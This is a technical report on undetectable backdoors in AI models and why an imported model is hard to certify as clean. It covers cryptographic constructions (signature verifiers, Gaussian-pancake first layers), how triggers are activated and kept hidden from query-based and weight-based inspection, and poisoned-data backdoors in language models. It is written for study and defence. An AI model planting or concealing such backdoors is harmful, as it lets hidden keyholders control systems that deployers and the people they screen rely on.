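# Undetectable Backdoors in AI Models and the Certification of Imported Models

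## What it would mean to certify a model as clean

A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden mechanism, planted by someone with access to the model while it was being made, that changes the model's output on inputs prepared with a secret. Researchers have planted backdoors in image classifiers since at least 2017. For some years, some researchers found new ways to hide backdoors and others found ways to detect them, with no agreed account of what it would take to hide one for good. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) supplied that account in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They also proved, on standard assumptions from cryptography, that for some kinds of model a supplier can plant a backdoor that no practicable test will find. This makes it harder to vouch for a model that somebody else made.

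Suppose an interior ministry receives a model's weights from a foreign supplier. It wants to use the model to match faces on its cameras against a watch list and to screen messages for threats. Before the ministry deploys either system, an examiner has to state whether the model is clean.

The examiner has the weights, which are the numbers (billions of them, in a large model) that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input. The examiner also has the code that runs the model and perhaps a training report, which is the supplier's own account of the data and methods. The examiner does not have the training data, the random numbers that the supplier drew during training, or a second copy of the model known to be clean. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes buyers of pre-trained models in much the same position,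 with only the delivered weights to judge by. The random numbers matter because training normally starts from weights drawn at random. In the backdoor constructions that Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectable by inspection of the weights, the supplier runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and cheats only in drawing the random numbers.

### Backdoors, errors and adversarial examples

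In this report, a model is a function whose code combines an input with the model's weights to produce an output. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, as the ministry's message screener sorts messages into "flag" and "pass". In face matching, the network usually turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the software reports a match when two lists are close together. A backdoor in the screener would let a chosen message pass, while one in the face matcher could stop a wanted man's photograph from matching his entry on the watch list, or make it match somebody harmless.

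The trigger is the input, or the change to an input, that activates the backdoor. The backdoor key is the secret that lets its holder turn ordinary inputs into triggering ones. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that buys a loan classifier from a fictional company, Snoogle. Snoogle keeps the key and sells a "profile-cleaning" service, telling customers how to alter a few bits of their application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier approves them. The ministry's supplier could sell the same service to smugglers, or keep it for its own government's agents.

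Unlike a backdoor, an ordinary error is not under anyone's control. If the matcher confuses two brothers in poor light, the examiner can measure how often that happens in a large enough trial and report the rate. But a trial will hardly ever include an input that triggers a backdoor.

Adversarial examples are more closely related to backdoors. They are inputs altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong, and trained classifiers commonly have them even when nobody has planted anything. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish the two by the secret key, which is needed to make a backdoored input, whereas anybody can search for an adversarial example. They add that the key works with smaller changes. For an input of d numbers, naturally occurring adversarial examples need a change of size about √d, while the backdoor needs one of about d^ε, where ε is a small positive number. If d = 10,000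 and ε = 0.25, these sizes are 100 and 10, ignoring constants.

The distinction is less clear than it sounds. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that in one of the 2022 constructions a person without the key can efficiently make stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. So a backdoor can be well hidden and still give its owner no ability that a competent outsider lacks. This should not reassure the ministry, because it means that more people can fool the model.

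### A guessing game

Cryptographers use a game to define exactly what it means for no test to find a backdoor. A referee has two piles of models, one from honest training and one with backdoors. The referee tosses a coin to choose a pile and hands a model from it to an examiner, who runs a test and answers "backdoored" or "clean".

Suppose the test answers "backdoored" for 90 in every 100 backdoored models and for 10 in every 100 clean ones. The difference between the two rates, 0.8, is the test's distinguishing advantage, and the examiner wins 90 rounds in 100. A weaker test might give that answer for 52 in 100 backdoored models and 50 in 100 clean ones. Its advantage is 0.02, and the examiner now wins 51 rounds in 100, against 50 for answering at random. In symbols, the advantage of a test A is

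|Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[A(clean model) = 1]|,

where 1 stands for the answer "backdoored".

In practice the examiner plays only one round, and the odds of a backdoor need not be even. If the ministry put the chance of a backdoor at 10 per cent before the test, an alarm from the good test raises it to 50 per cent. An alarm from the weak test raises it only to 10.4 per cent, which is hardly a reason to reject a supplier.

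A test counts as efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model or with the security parameter, a number n that sets how hard the secret is to guess. Doubling n then multiplies the work by a fixed factor, such as eight. Trying every possible n-bit key is not efficient, because doubling n squares the work. For a 128-bit key, a machine making a billion billion guesses a second would take about ten trillion years to try them all.

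Two piles of models are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage, one that eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², and one over any other polynomial as n grows. Statistical undetectability is stronger because it requires that no test, however much computing it uses, gets more than a small stated advantage. Two piles can differ and still be computationally indistinguishable. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains this by comparison with a loaded die. People can tell an ordinary loaded die from a fair one, but mathematicians can also construct two sources of random numbers that differ in an important respect and are extremely hard to tell apart.

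A hardness assumption is the claim that no efficient algorithm solves a particular mathematical problem. The claim is unproved, but a long record of failed attempts to find such an algorithm supports it. Proofs of undetectability rely on a hardness assumption because nobody knows how to prove outright that no efficient test for the backdoor exists. Cryptographers can show only that any efficient test that finds the backdoor would also give an efficient way to solve the hard problem.

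The assumptions vary in strength. For backdoors that must stay hidden only from people querying the model, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that one-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. Practically all cryptography requires at least this assumption. For backdoors that must stay hidden even from people inspecting the weights, they assume that specific problems are hard, such as finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions) or spotting a planted clique (a group of fully connected points hidden in a random network). Lattice problems underlie the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, so a test that exposed the lattice-based backdoors would also threaten that encryption.

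### The definitions of 2022

The formal definition compares two ways of making a model. Train is the honest training procedure: it takes samples of data and returns a classifier h. Its dishonest counterpart is a pair of algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor also takes samples of data, but returns a classifier h̃ together with a backdoor key, bk. Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns a new input x′ that meets two conditions:

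- x′ lies within a fixed small distance γ of x, so that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ;
- the classifier gives the opposite answer on it, so that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x), with the two categories written as +1 and −1.

If a model returns a score instead of a category, the keyholder also specifies in Activate which end of the scale they want, and the altered input must bring the score close to that end. With the ministry's screener, x would be a message that the model flags, and x′ would be a nearly identical message that it passes.

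Nothing so far requires secrecy. A backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for any source of data, the classifiers that come out of Backdoor are indistinguishable from those that come out of Train. Goldwasser and colleagues define three grades of this, according to what the person testing may see. (The terms "black-box" and "white-box" describe the examiner's access here. Elsewhere in the security literature they often describe the attacker's.)

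The weakest grade of undetectability covers an official who sees only summary statistics, such as the average error on a data set. Black-box undetectability covers an examiner who can run any inputs through the model and read the outputs but can't look inside. It means that no efficient test of this kind can do more than negligibly better than guessing. White-box undetectability extends this to an examiner who has the model's complete description, including every weight and connection. The ministry has the weights, so only white-box undetectability would defeat every efficient test it could run. A backdoor that is only black-box undetectable might be obvious to someone who reads the code.

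The definition alone implies that if honest training yields accurate classifiers, Backdoor must too, since otherwise a simple accuracy check would tell the two apart. Triggering inputs must therefore be vanishingly rare in ordinary data, and a good score in the ministry's trials is no evidence about whether a model has a backdoor of this sort. If the backdoor is undetectable, any efficient test that clears 95 per cent of honest models also clears 95 per cent of backdoored ones, give or take the negligible advantage. A stricter test would turn away honest suppliers at practically the same rate as dishonest ones.

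The definition also has limits that work in the examiner's favour. It describes procedures for making models and does not imply that every backdoor is undetectable; a careless supplier may leave traces that a routine check picks up. It also describes what happens as n grows, and does not specify how many hours of computing a successful test would take for one delivered file of fixed size. Someone would have to calculate that for the particular construction and n.

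Goldwasser and colleagues also define a backdoor as non-replicable if observed triggers do not help anyone without the key to make new ones. The simplest constructions lack this property. If the ministry's logs contained a hundred triggering photographs, someone who studied them could make another, because Activate only adds the key to the input, so that x′ = x + bk. Anyone who has a photograph from both before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

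The exact definition compares an attacker who has only the model with one who can also request backdoored versions of as many inputs as an efficient algorithm can handle. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every attacker of the second kind, some attacker with the model alone does practically as well at producing a new pair of nearby inputs for which the model gives different outputs. Backdoored inputs the attacker has already received don't count. The definition is comparative because the model may have natural adversarial examples that both attackers could find unaided, so no backdoor could meet a requirement that attackers find none. Non-replicability is bad for the ministry because the supplier keeps sole control of the backdoor however often the supplier's friends use it. A replicable backdoor would be exposed the first time somebody captured an input and its backdoored version, though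 everyone who saw the pair could then use the backdoor too.

### Clean compared with what?

Each of these definitions requires a reference distribution to compare against, which is the set of honestly made models with their probabilities. This distribution is well defined in the 2022 proofs because Train is a published algorithm that anyone can run. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses the same form of definition, again relative to a stated training procedure.

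An imported model comes with no such pile. The ministry has only one file. The supplier's procedure is private, and even a truthful training report would rarely let anyone repeat the run. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that pre-trained models have no canonical distribution of clean weights, so they construct one by adding a measured amount of random noise to the trained weights. They prove that the noisy copies give the same labels as the original if the original classifier decides its cases by a sufficient margin. The noisy copies are therefore harmless. They argue that a sound detector should pass these copies and so must be able to tell them from a backdoored model, which no efficient test can do under a standard hardness assumption.

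*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad et al., 2026) objects that no one's training produces weights with this noise, so the comparison is with an artificial population. The objection has some force for a buyer, because a ministry could refuse any model whose weights contain unexplained noise. This rule would exclude some harmless models and would not be "sound" in the proof's sense, but purchasing departments routinely reject harmless goods. The proof does not settle whether the noise would stand out against ordinary trained weights.

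The reference distribution in the 2024 work on language models raises a similar doubt. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that even its honest models must contain obfuscated circuits, which are computations scrambled so that nobody can follow them. An examiner who found one in a delivered model might well reject the model, whether or not it had a backdoor.

Eggen and colleagues do not use an artificial reference, so detection in their setting means deciding which of two unknown distributions the weights came from. They conjecture that this is intractable but do not prove it. Without a reference distribution, nobody can prove that the backdoor is hidden, and the examiner cannot say what a normal set of weights would have looked like.

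### Two meanings of "clean"

An examiner who certifies a model as clean might mean that nobody planted a backdoor in it (a clean history) or that no input makes it do what an attacker chooses (clean behaviour). A model can have either without the other.

A supplier may plant a backdoor that later stops working, for instance because the ministry retrained the model on its own data and happened to erase the trigger. The model may then behave acceptably even though the supplier tampered with it. That could be enough for a ministry that cares only about its cameras, but not for one that wants to know whether it can trust the supplier.

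The opposite case is more common. An honestly trained model with ordinary adversarial examples has a clean history, but anybody with time and a copy of the weights can still find photographs that fool it. Eggen and colleagues go further and claim that all trained networks contain internal directions that an attacker can exploit as backdoors, so these "need not be planted, only identified". They reason that a network that has learned to separate two classes must encode a direction leading from one to the other. Their attack only partly supports the claim, because it still alters the weights of one layer to amplify such a direction.

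Attempts to define cleanliness tend to mix the two meanings. Choudhary and colleagues call a classifier functionally clean if it does its intended task and is not susceptible to a trigger that an attacker planted. They describe this condition as purely behavioural, so any classifier that gives the same labels as a clean one on every input is also clean. But whether an attacker planted a trigger depends on the model's history, and two models can agree on every input even though only one of their makers holds a key.

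Bogdanov and colleagues describe a class of models where this happens almost literally. These models first use a fixed table of random numbers to compress an input of n numbers into a much shorter list of m. There are 2ⁿ patterns that add 1 to some of the input numbers and subtract 1 from the rest. With n = 20 and m = 2, that makes about a million patterns, and a typical one moves the compressed pair by a distance of about 6. Among so many, though, there will usually be one that moves it by only about a hundredth. Adding that pattern to any input hardly changes the compressed version, and because the later layers roughly preserve distances, the final output hardly changes either. A face matcher of this design would therefore count the two inputs as a match, even though they differ in every number.

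At n = 20, a laptop finds the pattern immediately. As n grows relative to m, the best pattern gets better, with a shift that shrinks roughly as 2^(−n/m), but the search becomes hopeless. Bogdanov and colleagues show that honestly made models in this class contain such colliding inputs, and that no efficient algorithm can find any if lattice problems are hard. These models therefore fail a strict reading of the test of clean behaviour, but they are safe in practice because nobody can produce the inputs.

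If the definition is changed to require only that nobody can find a bad input, whether a model is clean depends on its history. "Nobody" includes the supplier, which can produce colliding inputs if and only if it knew a pattern from the start. The weights hold almost no evidence of whether it did. Backdoored models in this class are statistically undetectable, meaning that any test's advantage shrinks towards zero as n grows relative to m. The hardness assumption is still needed, but only to keep outsiders from finding the patterns. An examiner with unlimited computing could list every colliding pattern in the ministry's model and still have next to no idea whether the supplier had known one of them beforehand.

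## Testing the model from the outside

The simplest way to examine a model is to give it inputs and look at the outputs. Suppose the ministry draws n messages at random from its own traffic, has officers label them by hand, and finds that the screener sorts every one correctly. If the screener's true failure rate on this traffic were p, the chance of seeing no errors would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So the ministry can say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If it tests a million messages and finds no errors, that limit is about 3 in a million.

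A ministry that screens ten million messages a day could expect no more than about 30 failures a day. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses the same formula in reverse to calculate how many tests it takes to find a given fault. If a fault affects one input in 1,000, an examiner needs 1,000 random queries on average to find it, and 2,996 for a 95 per cent chance.

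The bound covers only inputs from the same source as the tests. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with hardly any snow, though one owner drives in snow on nearly every trip. With a backdoor, someone creates this mismatch on purpose. The ministry's sample contains practically no triggers, but a smuggler who has paid the supplier may send only inputs that contain them.

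To put a number on this, let ε be the share of triggering inputs in the tests, δ their share in use, and L the extra harm that a triggering input does, on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava proves that any estimate of the risk in use, based on m random tests, has a worst-case average error of at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

If ε is one in a billion, δ is a half and L is 1, the true risk is 50 percentage points higher with the backdoor. With no tests, the formula gives a minimum error of 12.5 points. A million tests lower this to 12.49.

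Srivastava shows that choosing each query in light of earlier answers does not help an examiner if a random-looking function scatters the triggers over the whole range of inputs. Every query then has the same chance ε of hitting a trigger, however the examiner picks it, and m queries succeed with probability at most mε. But triggers scattered in this way are on average just as rare in real use, so an attacker needs a secret that makes them easy to find.

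### A checksum with a secret answer

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a version of the backdoor that needs hardly any cryptography. The supplier divides the numbers that make up an input into n groups and picks a secret string v of n bits. A small circuit checks whether the count of non-negative numbers in each group is odd or even. The checksum passes if the result matches the corresponding bit of v in every group. A switch at the end of the network normally outputs the classifier's answer, but when the checksum passes, it outputs the sign of one input number, which the keyholder can set.

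Suppose an input has twelve numbers in three groups of four, and v = 101. The checksum passes only if the first and third groups each contain an odd number of negative numbers and the second contains an even number. The keyholder can correct a wrong group by flipping the sign of one number in it. With n groups, passing the checksum therefore takes at most n sign changes, and choosing the output takes one more. The keyholder can pick numbers close to zero to keep the changes small.

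An input chosen without knowledge of v passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 128 this is about 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸, so a billion random queries have about a 3 in 10³⁰ chance of triggering the backdoor. The examiner would need about 10³⁹ queries for a 95 per cent chance. The examiner also cannot work towards v gradually, because an input that matches 127 of the 128 groups gets exactly the same response as one that matches none, and each failed query rules out only one candidate for v.

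The checksum is therefore enough to hide the backdoor from someone who can only query the model, and this does not depend on any unproved assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues replace it because it has two weaknesses. Anyone who looks at the network's structure can see the circuit. Worse for the supplier, the backdoor is replicable, because v is stored in the network and anyone who reads it can make triggers too.

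Captured triggers also let the ministry make new inputs that pass the checksum. With three triggers, it can build a fourth by making each number non-negative where exactly one or all three of the captured inputs are non-negative, and negative elsewhere. The three odd-or-even patterns then add up to v again in every group, so the new input passes. The ministry doesn't need to know v or how the supplier grouped the numbers.

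### Signatures in place of the checksum

A digital signature scheme removes the second weakness. It uses a pair of keys, a secret signing key and a public verification key. The signing algorithm uses the signing key to produce a signature for a message, which is a string of bits. The verifying algorithm uses the verification key to check whether a signature is valid for a given message, and accepts or rejects it. Phones use such schemes to check that a software update comes from its maker.

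The scheme is unforgeable if no efficient algorithm that has only the verification key can produce a new valid signature, except with negligible probability. This must hold even when the forger has collected genuine signatures on many messages of its choice. The strong form of the definition, which the backdoor proof uses, also rules out making a second signature for a message that already has one.

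Goldwasser and colleagues treat the model's input as a string of bits in three parts, (w, y, σ). The last part, σ, has room for a signature of n bits, y is a single bit, and w is everything else. If h is the original classifier, the backdoored classifier h̃ gives

- (−1)^y, if σ is a valid signature on (w, y);
- h(w, y, σ), otherwise.

The verifier runs beside the classifier and overrides it only when the input contains a valid signature. To use the backdoor, the keyholder takes any input, sets y to 0 to get the answer +1 or to 1 to get −1, signs (w, y), and writes the signature into the last part of the input. This changes at most n + 1 bits, where n is the length of the signature. For a 512-bit signature, that is at most 513 bits, or a Euclidean distance of about 22.6.

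By the theorem, if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoor that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable. One-way functions are enough because cryptographers have shown how to build strongly unforgeable signatures from any of them. The supplier can add the backdoor to a finished model that somebody else made, because doing so requires neither the training data nor any retraining.

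The proof shows that any practical test for the backdoor would also provide a practical way to forge signatures. The backdoored and honest models give identical answers until the test submits an input that contains a valid signature. A test with a distinguishing advantage of, say, 10 per cent must therefore submit such an input in at least 10 per cent of its runs on the backdoored model. Someone who has only the verification key could train a classifier, attach the verifier, run the test on the result, and check each query with the verification key. The first query that passes contains a signature made without the signing key, which is a forgery. This method would succeed with a probability at least equal to the test's advantage.

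This argument applies to any efficient test that uses only the model's answers, whether it chooses its queries by random sampling, by search with another AI model or by a method not yet invented. A clean copy of the same classifier would not help, because the examiner could not find an input on which the two disagree.

Robustness tests, which search for small changes to an input that flip the model's answer, fail in the same way. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that even if a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, with no adversarial examples, a supplier could add the backdoor to one of them. Every input would then have an adversarial example, but no efficient search would find any. A robustness certificate based on such a search is therefore worthless against the keyholder.

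### What the code shows

With the weights and the code, the ministry can read the verification key and the rule by which a valid signature overrides the classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even then, no efficient procedure will find an input on which h̃ and h differ. Unforgeability is defined against a forger who already has the verification key, and the code contains nothing else that would help.

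Weaker designs fail if the tester can read the code. Srivastava describes a backdoor based on a trapdoor function f, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. An input made of two parts, x and π, is a trigger when f(π) = x. Anyone who can compute f can make a trigger by choosing any π and calculating x. Srivastava therefore has to assume that the tester cannot compute f, and so has practically no chance of finding a trigger. That assumption is false for a ministry that can extract f from the delivered model. Unforgeability prevents this attack too, because it protects every message, including meaningless ones that a forger finds by working backwards.

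The examiner may thus know that a backdoor exists and still be unable to demonstrate it. That is awkward in a dispute with the supplier, but the examiner still has enough evidence to refuse the model, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the verification circuit. Someone who compares the delivered network with the published design would notice an extra branch that can take over the output.

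A supplier could make the branch less conspicuous by using a lattice-based signature scheme. Some of these schemes have verifiers that fit into a neural network only four layers deep, so adding one to a deeper classifier does not increase its depth. Goldwasser and colleagues think such networks look more like naturally trained ones, but they do not prove that anybody would be fooled. The supplier could also obfuscate the circuit, a method that belongs with the inspection of deep networks.

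An examiner who does find the circuit can use the verification key to recognise triggering inputs, but not to make them. The ministry could then run the verifier over its stored traffic to learn who had been using the backdoor.

### A working version for image classifiers

The theorem does not establish how well such a backdoor works in ordinary software. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built one for image classifiers in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*. They hide a short message and its signature in the lowest bits of pixels at fixed positions, which changes the image too little to see. Before the model answers, a decoder reads these bits and a verifier checks the signature. If it is valid, the software swaps the scores of the classifier's first choice and a wrong class. The backdoor does not change the classifying network itself.

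Ngo and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18, a widely used image network, on two standard datasets. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet has a thousand classes, and they scaled its images to 224 by 224 pixels. The table gives the percentage of images the model classified correctly.

| Images | Signature scheme | Clean model | Backdoored, signature misplaced | Backdoored, valid signature |
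|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ed25519 | 92.29 | 92.29 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | Ed25519 | 80.11 | 80.11 | 1.03 |
| ImageNet | Dilithium2 | 80.11 | 80.11 | 1.03 |

The backdoored model scores exactly the same as the clean one when the signature is in the wrong place, but it is almost always wrong when a valid signature is in the right place. On CIFAR-10 it then does far worse than the 10 per cent expected from guessing, because the hidden message contains the true label and the software uses it to pick a different class.

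Ed25519, a common signature scheme, produces 512-bit signatures, which fit easily among the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image. Dilithium2 is designed to withstand quantum computers, but its signatures are about 19,000 bits long, so Ngo and colleagues could use it only on the larger images.

This version has practical weaknesses that the theorem does not take into account, including slower speed. On ImageNet with Dilithium2, reading and checking the hidden bits made an activated model take up to 25.8 times as long as a clean ResNet-18. The published algorithm does this for every image, whether or not a trigger is present, so an examiner who times the model should notice the delay. The definition of black-box undetectability covers only the model's answers, not how long they take. The relative delay is smaller for larger networks, and Ngo and colleagues expect that parallel computing and better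 ways of hiding the bits would reduce it.

The trigger is also fragile, since a single misplaced pixel stops it from working, and the attacker needs access to the raw image file. A wanted man could hardly get a valid signature past a camera by altering his face, because the camera, its compression and any resizing would scramble the lowest bits. The ministry's face matcher is more exposed where people upload files, such as their own passport photographs. A message screener takes in digital text directly, so the sender controls every character.

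A supplier caught with such a circuit could offer an innocent explanation. Ngo and colleagues propose the same arrangement of classifier and verifier for three legitimate purposes: proving who owns a model, restricting it to paying users, and tracing which customer leaked a copy. To prove ownership, the owner submits 100 signed images, and the model returns the wrong labels the owner chose in advance for all of them. A ministry cannot judge a circuit's purpose from its signature checks, but it can test whether a valid signature changes the model's answer. If it does, the keyholder has some control over the model, whatever the circuit is for.

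### When the examiner captures a trigger

Suppose the ministry's logs contain a message that the screener should have flagged but did not. The examiner, who for now can only query the model, runs the message again, and the screener passes it again. This could be an ordinary error or a natural adversarial example rather than a backdoor. Changing the message one bit at a time is a useful check. In the construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, the signature covers all the rest of the input, so changing any bit makes the signature invalid and restores the classifier's normal answer. An ordinary mistake usually persists through some of these changes.

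The examiner now has evidence of a backdoor and can block this one message. But because the backdoor is non-replicable, the examiner cannot use the captured message to build a set of triggers for training a filter or finding out which kinds of message the backdoor affects.

The proof of non-replicability starts with an attacker who has collected many triggers and then produces a new pair of nearby inputs with different answers. By strong unforgeability, a new signature can't be the cause of the different answers, so the pair must be a natural adversarial example of the original classifier. Someone with only the model could have found it just as well by replacing its verification key with their own, signing practice triggers with the matching signing key, and running the attacker's method on those. The practice triggers work as well as real ones for this purpose, so the real ones gave the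 attacker no advantage.

The guarantee depends on what the signature covers. In the image version by Ngo and colleagues, the signed message contains only a text chosen by the attacker and the picture's true label, not the picture itself. They describe their backdoor as non-replicable, but nothing in the published algorithm ties a signature to one image. An examiner who captured a single triggering picture could apparently copy the lowest bits of its pixels onto any other picture of the same size and activate the backdoor there. Ngo and colleagues do not report trying this. If it works, their version has the same defect as the simple constructions, in which one captured example is enough. The defect would come from how they programmed the scheme, whose proof is sound.

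### What red-teaming still catches

Red-teaming means having people or programs try to make a model misbehave. It can still be useful despite the theorem, because many backdoors are very different from the one the theorem describes. Most published backdoors for language models come from poisoned training data. The attacker adds examples that pair a certain word, phrase or style with the response they want, and the model learns the connection.

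If the trigger is a single word, an examiner can find it by brute force. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 words and each test message contains 1,000 of them chosen at random. A given word then appears in about one message in a hundred, so about 100 messages should be enough to set off the backdoor. A trigger that requires two particular words together takes about 10,000 messages, and one that requires three takes about a million. A ten-word trigger would take about 10²⁰ messages, which is infeasible. These estimates assume that the backdoor still fires in a jumble of unrelated words and that the examiner recognises the response as wrong.

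Learned triggers are also often imprecise. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, planted three kinds of backdoor from the earlier literature in four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 10,000 triggering examples each time. The trigger was a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern of words, and the response was a fixed hostile sentence. On average, the models produced that sentence for 76 to 89 per cent of new inputs with the trigger and 9 to 18 per cent of inputs without it. Even at the 9 per cent rate, about 30 similar queries without the trigger would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing the sentence at least once.

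Kaneko also proves that backdoors of this type can't have the protection that signatures give. If an attacker can put a trigger rule into a model only through the labels on poisoned examples, the training run has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender who knows the training method and has as many labelled examples can repeat the run and learn the same rule. Captured triggers therefore eventually reveal any rule that poisoning can install, since poisoning can't install a rule that is too hard to learn.

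An experiment with secret rules about lists of 16 numbers matched the proof's prediction. In one case the rule depended on whether the number in a single secret position was large. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and defenders who trained on similar examples reached 85 to 93 per cent. In the other case the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights. Neither the attacker's models nor the defenders did better than chance on new inputs, although the attacker's models had memorised much of their training data. On the three backdoors from the literature, the defenders came within about two percentage points of the attackers.

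These defenders already had correctly labeled examples, which are hard for a red team to get. With access to the weights, Kaneko could get usable examples by running an existing search tool on triggers that required several strings together. The tool worked for up to eight strings, but with ten, most runs failed within the limit of 10,000 examples. Somebody who can only query the model has less information. If an attacker poisons the data with a single long random password as the trigger, and the model learns to respond only to the whole password, guessing it is as hopeless as guessing the checksum. The difference is that the first captured message containing the password reveals it.

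How much this helps the ministry depends on who the attacker is. An outsider who can only poison the supplier's training data is likely to leave a backdoor that captured triggers expose. But Kaneko excludes attackers who write to the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training, and a supplier can do both.

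## Inspecting the weights: the first proofs

An examiner who has the weights can refuse a model with the signature backdoor, because the circuit that checks signatures is visible in the network. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe two backdoors that add no circuit, because the supplier tampers only with the random numbers that make up the network's first layer. If certain mathematical problems are hard, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting networks from honestly trained ones, even if the examiner has every weight and all the training data.

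### Random Fourier Features

The better hidden of the two backdoors is for networks trained with Random Fourier Features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007 as a faster substitute for kernel methods. Kernel methods classify an input by its similarity to the training examples and are slow when there are many examples.

The network has one hidden layer of m units. Each unit i has a list of weights gᵢ, one for each of the d numbers in the input x. It multiplies each input number by its weight and adds up the products, which gives the inner product ⟨gᵢ, x⟩. It then adds an offset bᵢ and takes a cosine. The classifier multiplies each cosine by a further weight wᵢ, adds up the results, and answers with the sign of the total:

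h(x) = sgn( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ).

Because of the factor 2π, the number ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ measures turns around a circle. Values of 0.25 and 1.25 give the same position, a quarter turn from the start.

In honest training, the program draws every number in gᵢ independently from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It draws bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1. It then fits only the wᵢ to the data, leaving gᵢ and bᵢ unchanged. The backdoor works with any efficient method of training the wᵢ that leaves a small margin between the totals and zero, including those designed to produce provably robust linear classifiers.

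### Half a turn for every unit

The supplier chooses a secret list of d numbers, the backdoor key bk, and draws each unit's first-layer weights gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ is very close to a half-integer, such as −0.5, 1.5 or 4.5. To use the backdoor, the keyholder adds bk to the input, which advances unit i's cosine by ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ turns. Whole turns leave a cosine unchanged and a half turn reverses its sign, so every cosine changes sign, and so does the total.

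With only two input numbers, each unit's two weights can be plotted as a point on a map, with the first weight measured eastwards and the second northwards. Honest weights form a round cloud that is densest in the middle. If the key is (2, 0), twice the first weight must be a half-integer while the second weight can be anything, so all the points lie on north–south lines at ±0.25, ±0.75, ±1.25 and so on. The cloud keeps its round outline but now consists of thin parallel stripes, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes".

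A unit with weights (0.75, −1.1) lies on one of the stripes. If an input puts it at 0.1 of a turn, its cosine is 0.81. Adding the key to the input moves the unit forward 1.5 turns to 1.6, where its cosine is −0.81. The key moves a unit with weights (−0.25, 0.4) back half a turn, which also changes the sign of its cosine.

In the actual construction the stripes have some width, so the inner products are only within a small tolerance t of a half-integer. Each reversed cosine is slightly off, and the errors can add up to roughly √m × t in the total. The answer still flips if the original total was further from zero than that, so the proof needs a margin.

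The keyholder also wants the change to the input to be small, so the key is nonzero on only k of the d input numbers, and its length is 2√k. Goldwasser and colleagues let k be any fixed root of d. With d = 10,000 and k = 100, the keyholder alters one input number in a hundred and moves the input a total distance of 20.

### From a test to a lattice algorithm

The stripes would be easy to see on a two-dimensional map. With many inputs, the examiner can only line the points up along one direction at a time, and the stripes show only if that direction is almost exactly the secret one. If the key has length 8, there are eight stripes per unit of distance, and at five degrees from the secret direction they blur into a bell curve with a ripple of about 0.01 per cent. In 100 dimensions, fewer than one direction in 10¹⁰⁰ is within five degrees of the secret one.

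This rules out searching at random, but an examiner might have a cleverer method. The argument that no efficient method exists relies on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced in 2021. Somebody receives many pairs (y, z). Each y is a list of standard normal numbers, and z is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on y through a secret direction s of length 1:

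z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1).

Here γ is a fixed scale, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. If γ = 8, ⟨y, s⟩ = 0.3 and e = 0.01, then z is the fractional part of 2.41, which is 0.41. The problem is to distinguish such pairs from pairs in which z is a random number independent of y.

If an examiner had an efficient test for the backdoor, a cryptographer could use it to solve CLWE by keeping only the pairs with z close to ½ and running the test on the lists y that remain. If the pairs contain a secret s, γ⟨y, s⟩ is close to a half-integer for every remaining y, so the lists have the stripes that the backdoor needs, with γs as the key. If z is unrelated to y, the selection makes no difference and the lists contain ordinary normally distributed numbers.

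The cryptographer then builds a network with these lists as its first-layer weights, filling in random numbers from a normal distribution for the inputs that the key does not use. She trains the last layer on any data and runs the examiner's test. The network has a backdoor only in the first case, so she can tell from the result which kind of pairs she had.

Bruna and colleagues had already shown that an efficient algorithm for CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for two problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). One is to decide whether the shortest non-zero vector in a lattice is below a given length or much above it. The other is to find a full set of independent vectors that are all nearly as short as possible. The backdoor is therefore undetectable if at least one of these problems is hard for quantum computers. The proof requires that γ be at least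 2√k and that the errors not be too small.

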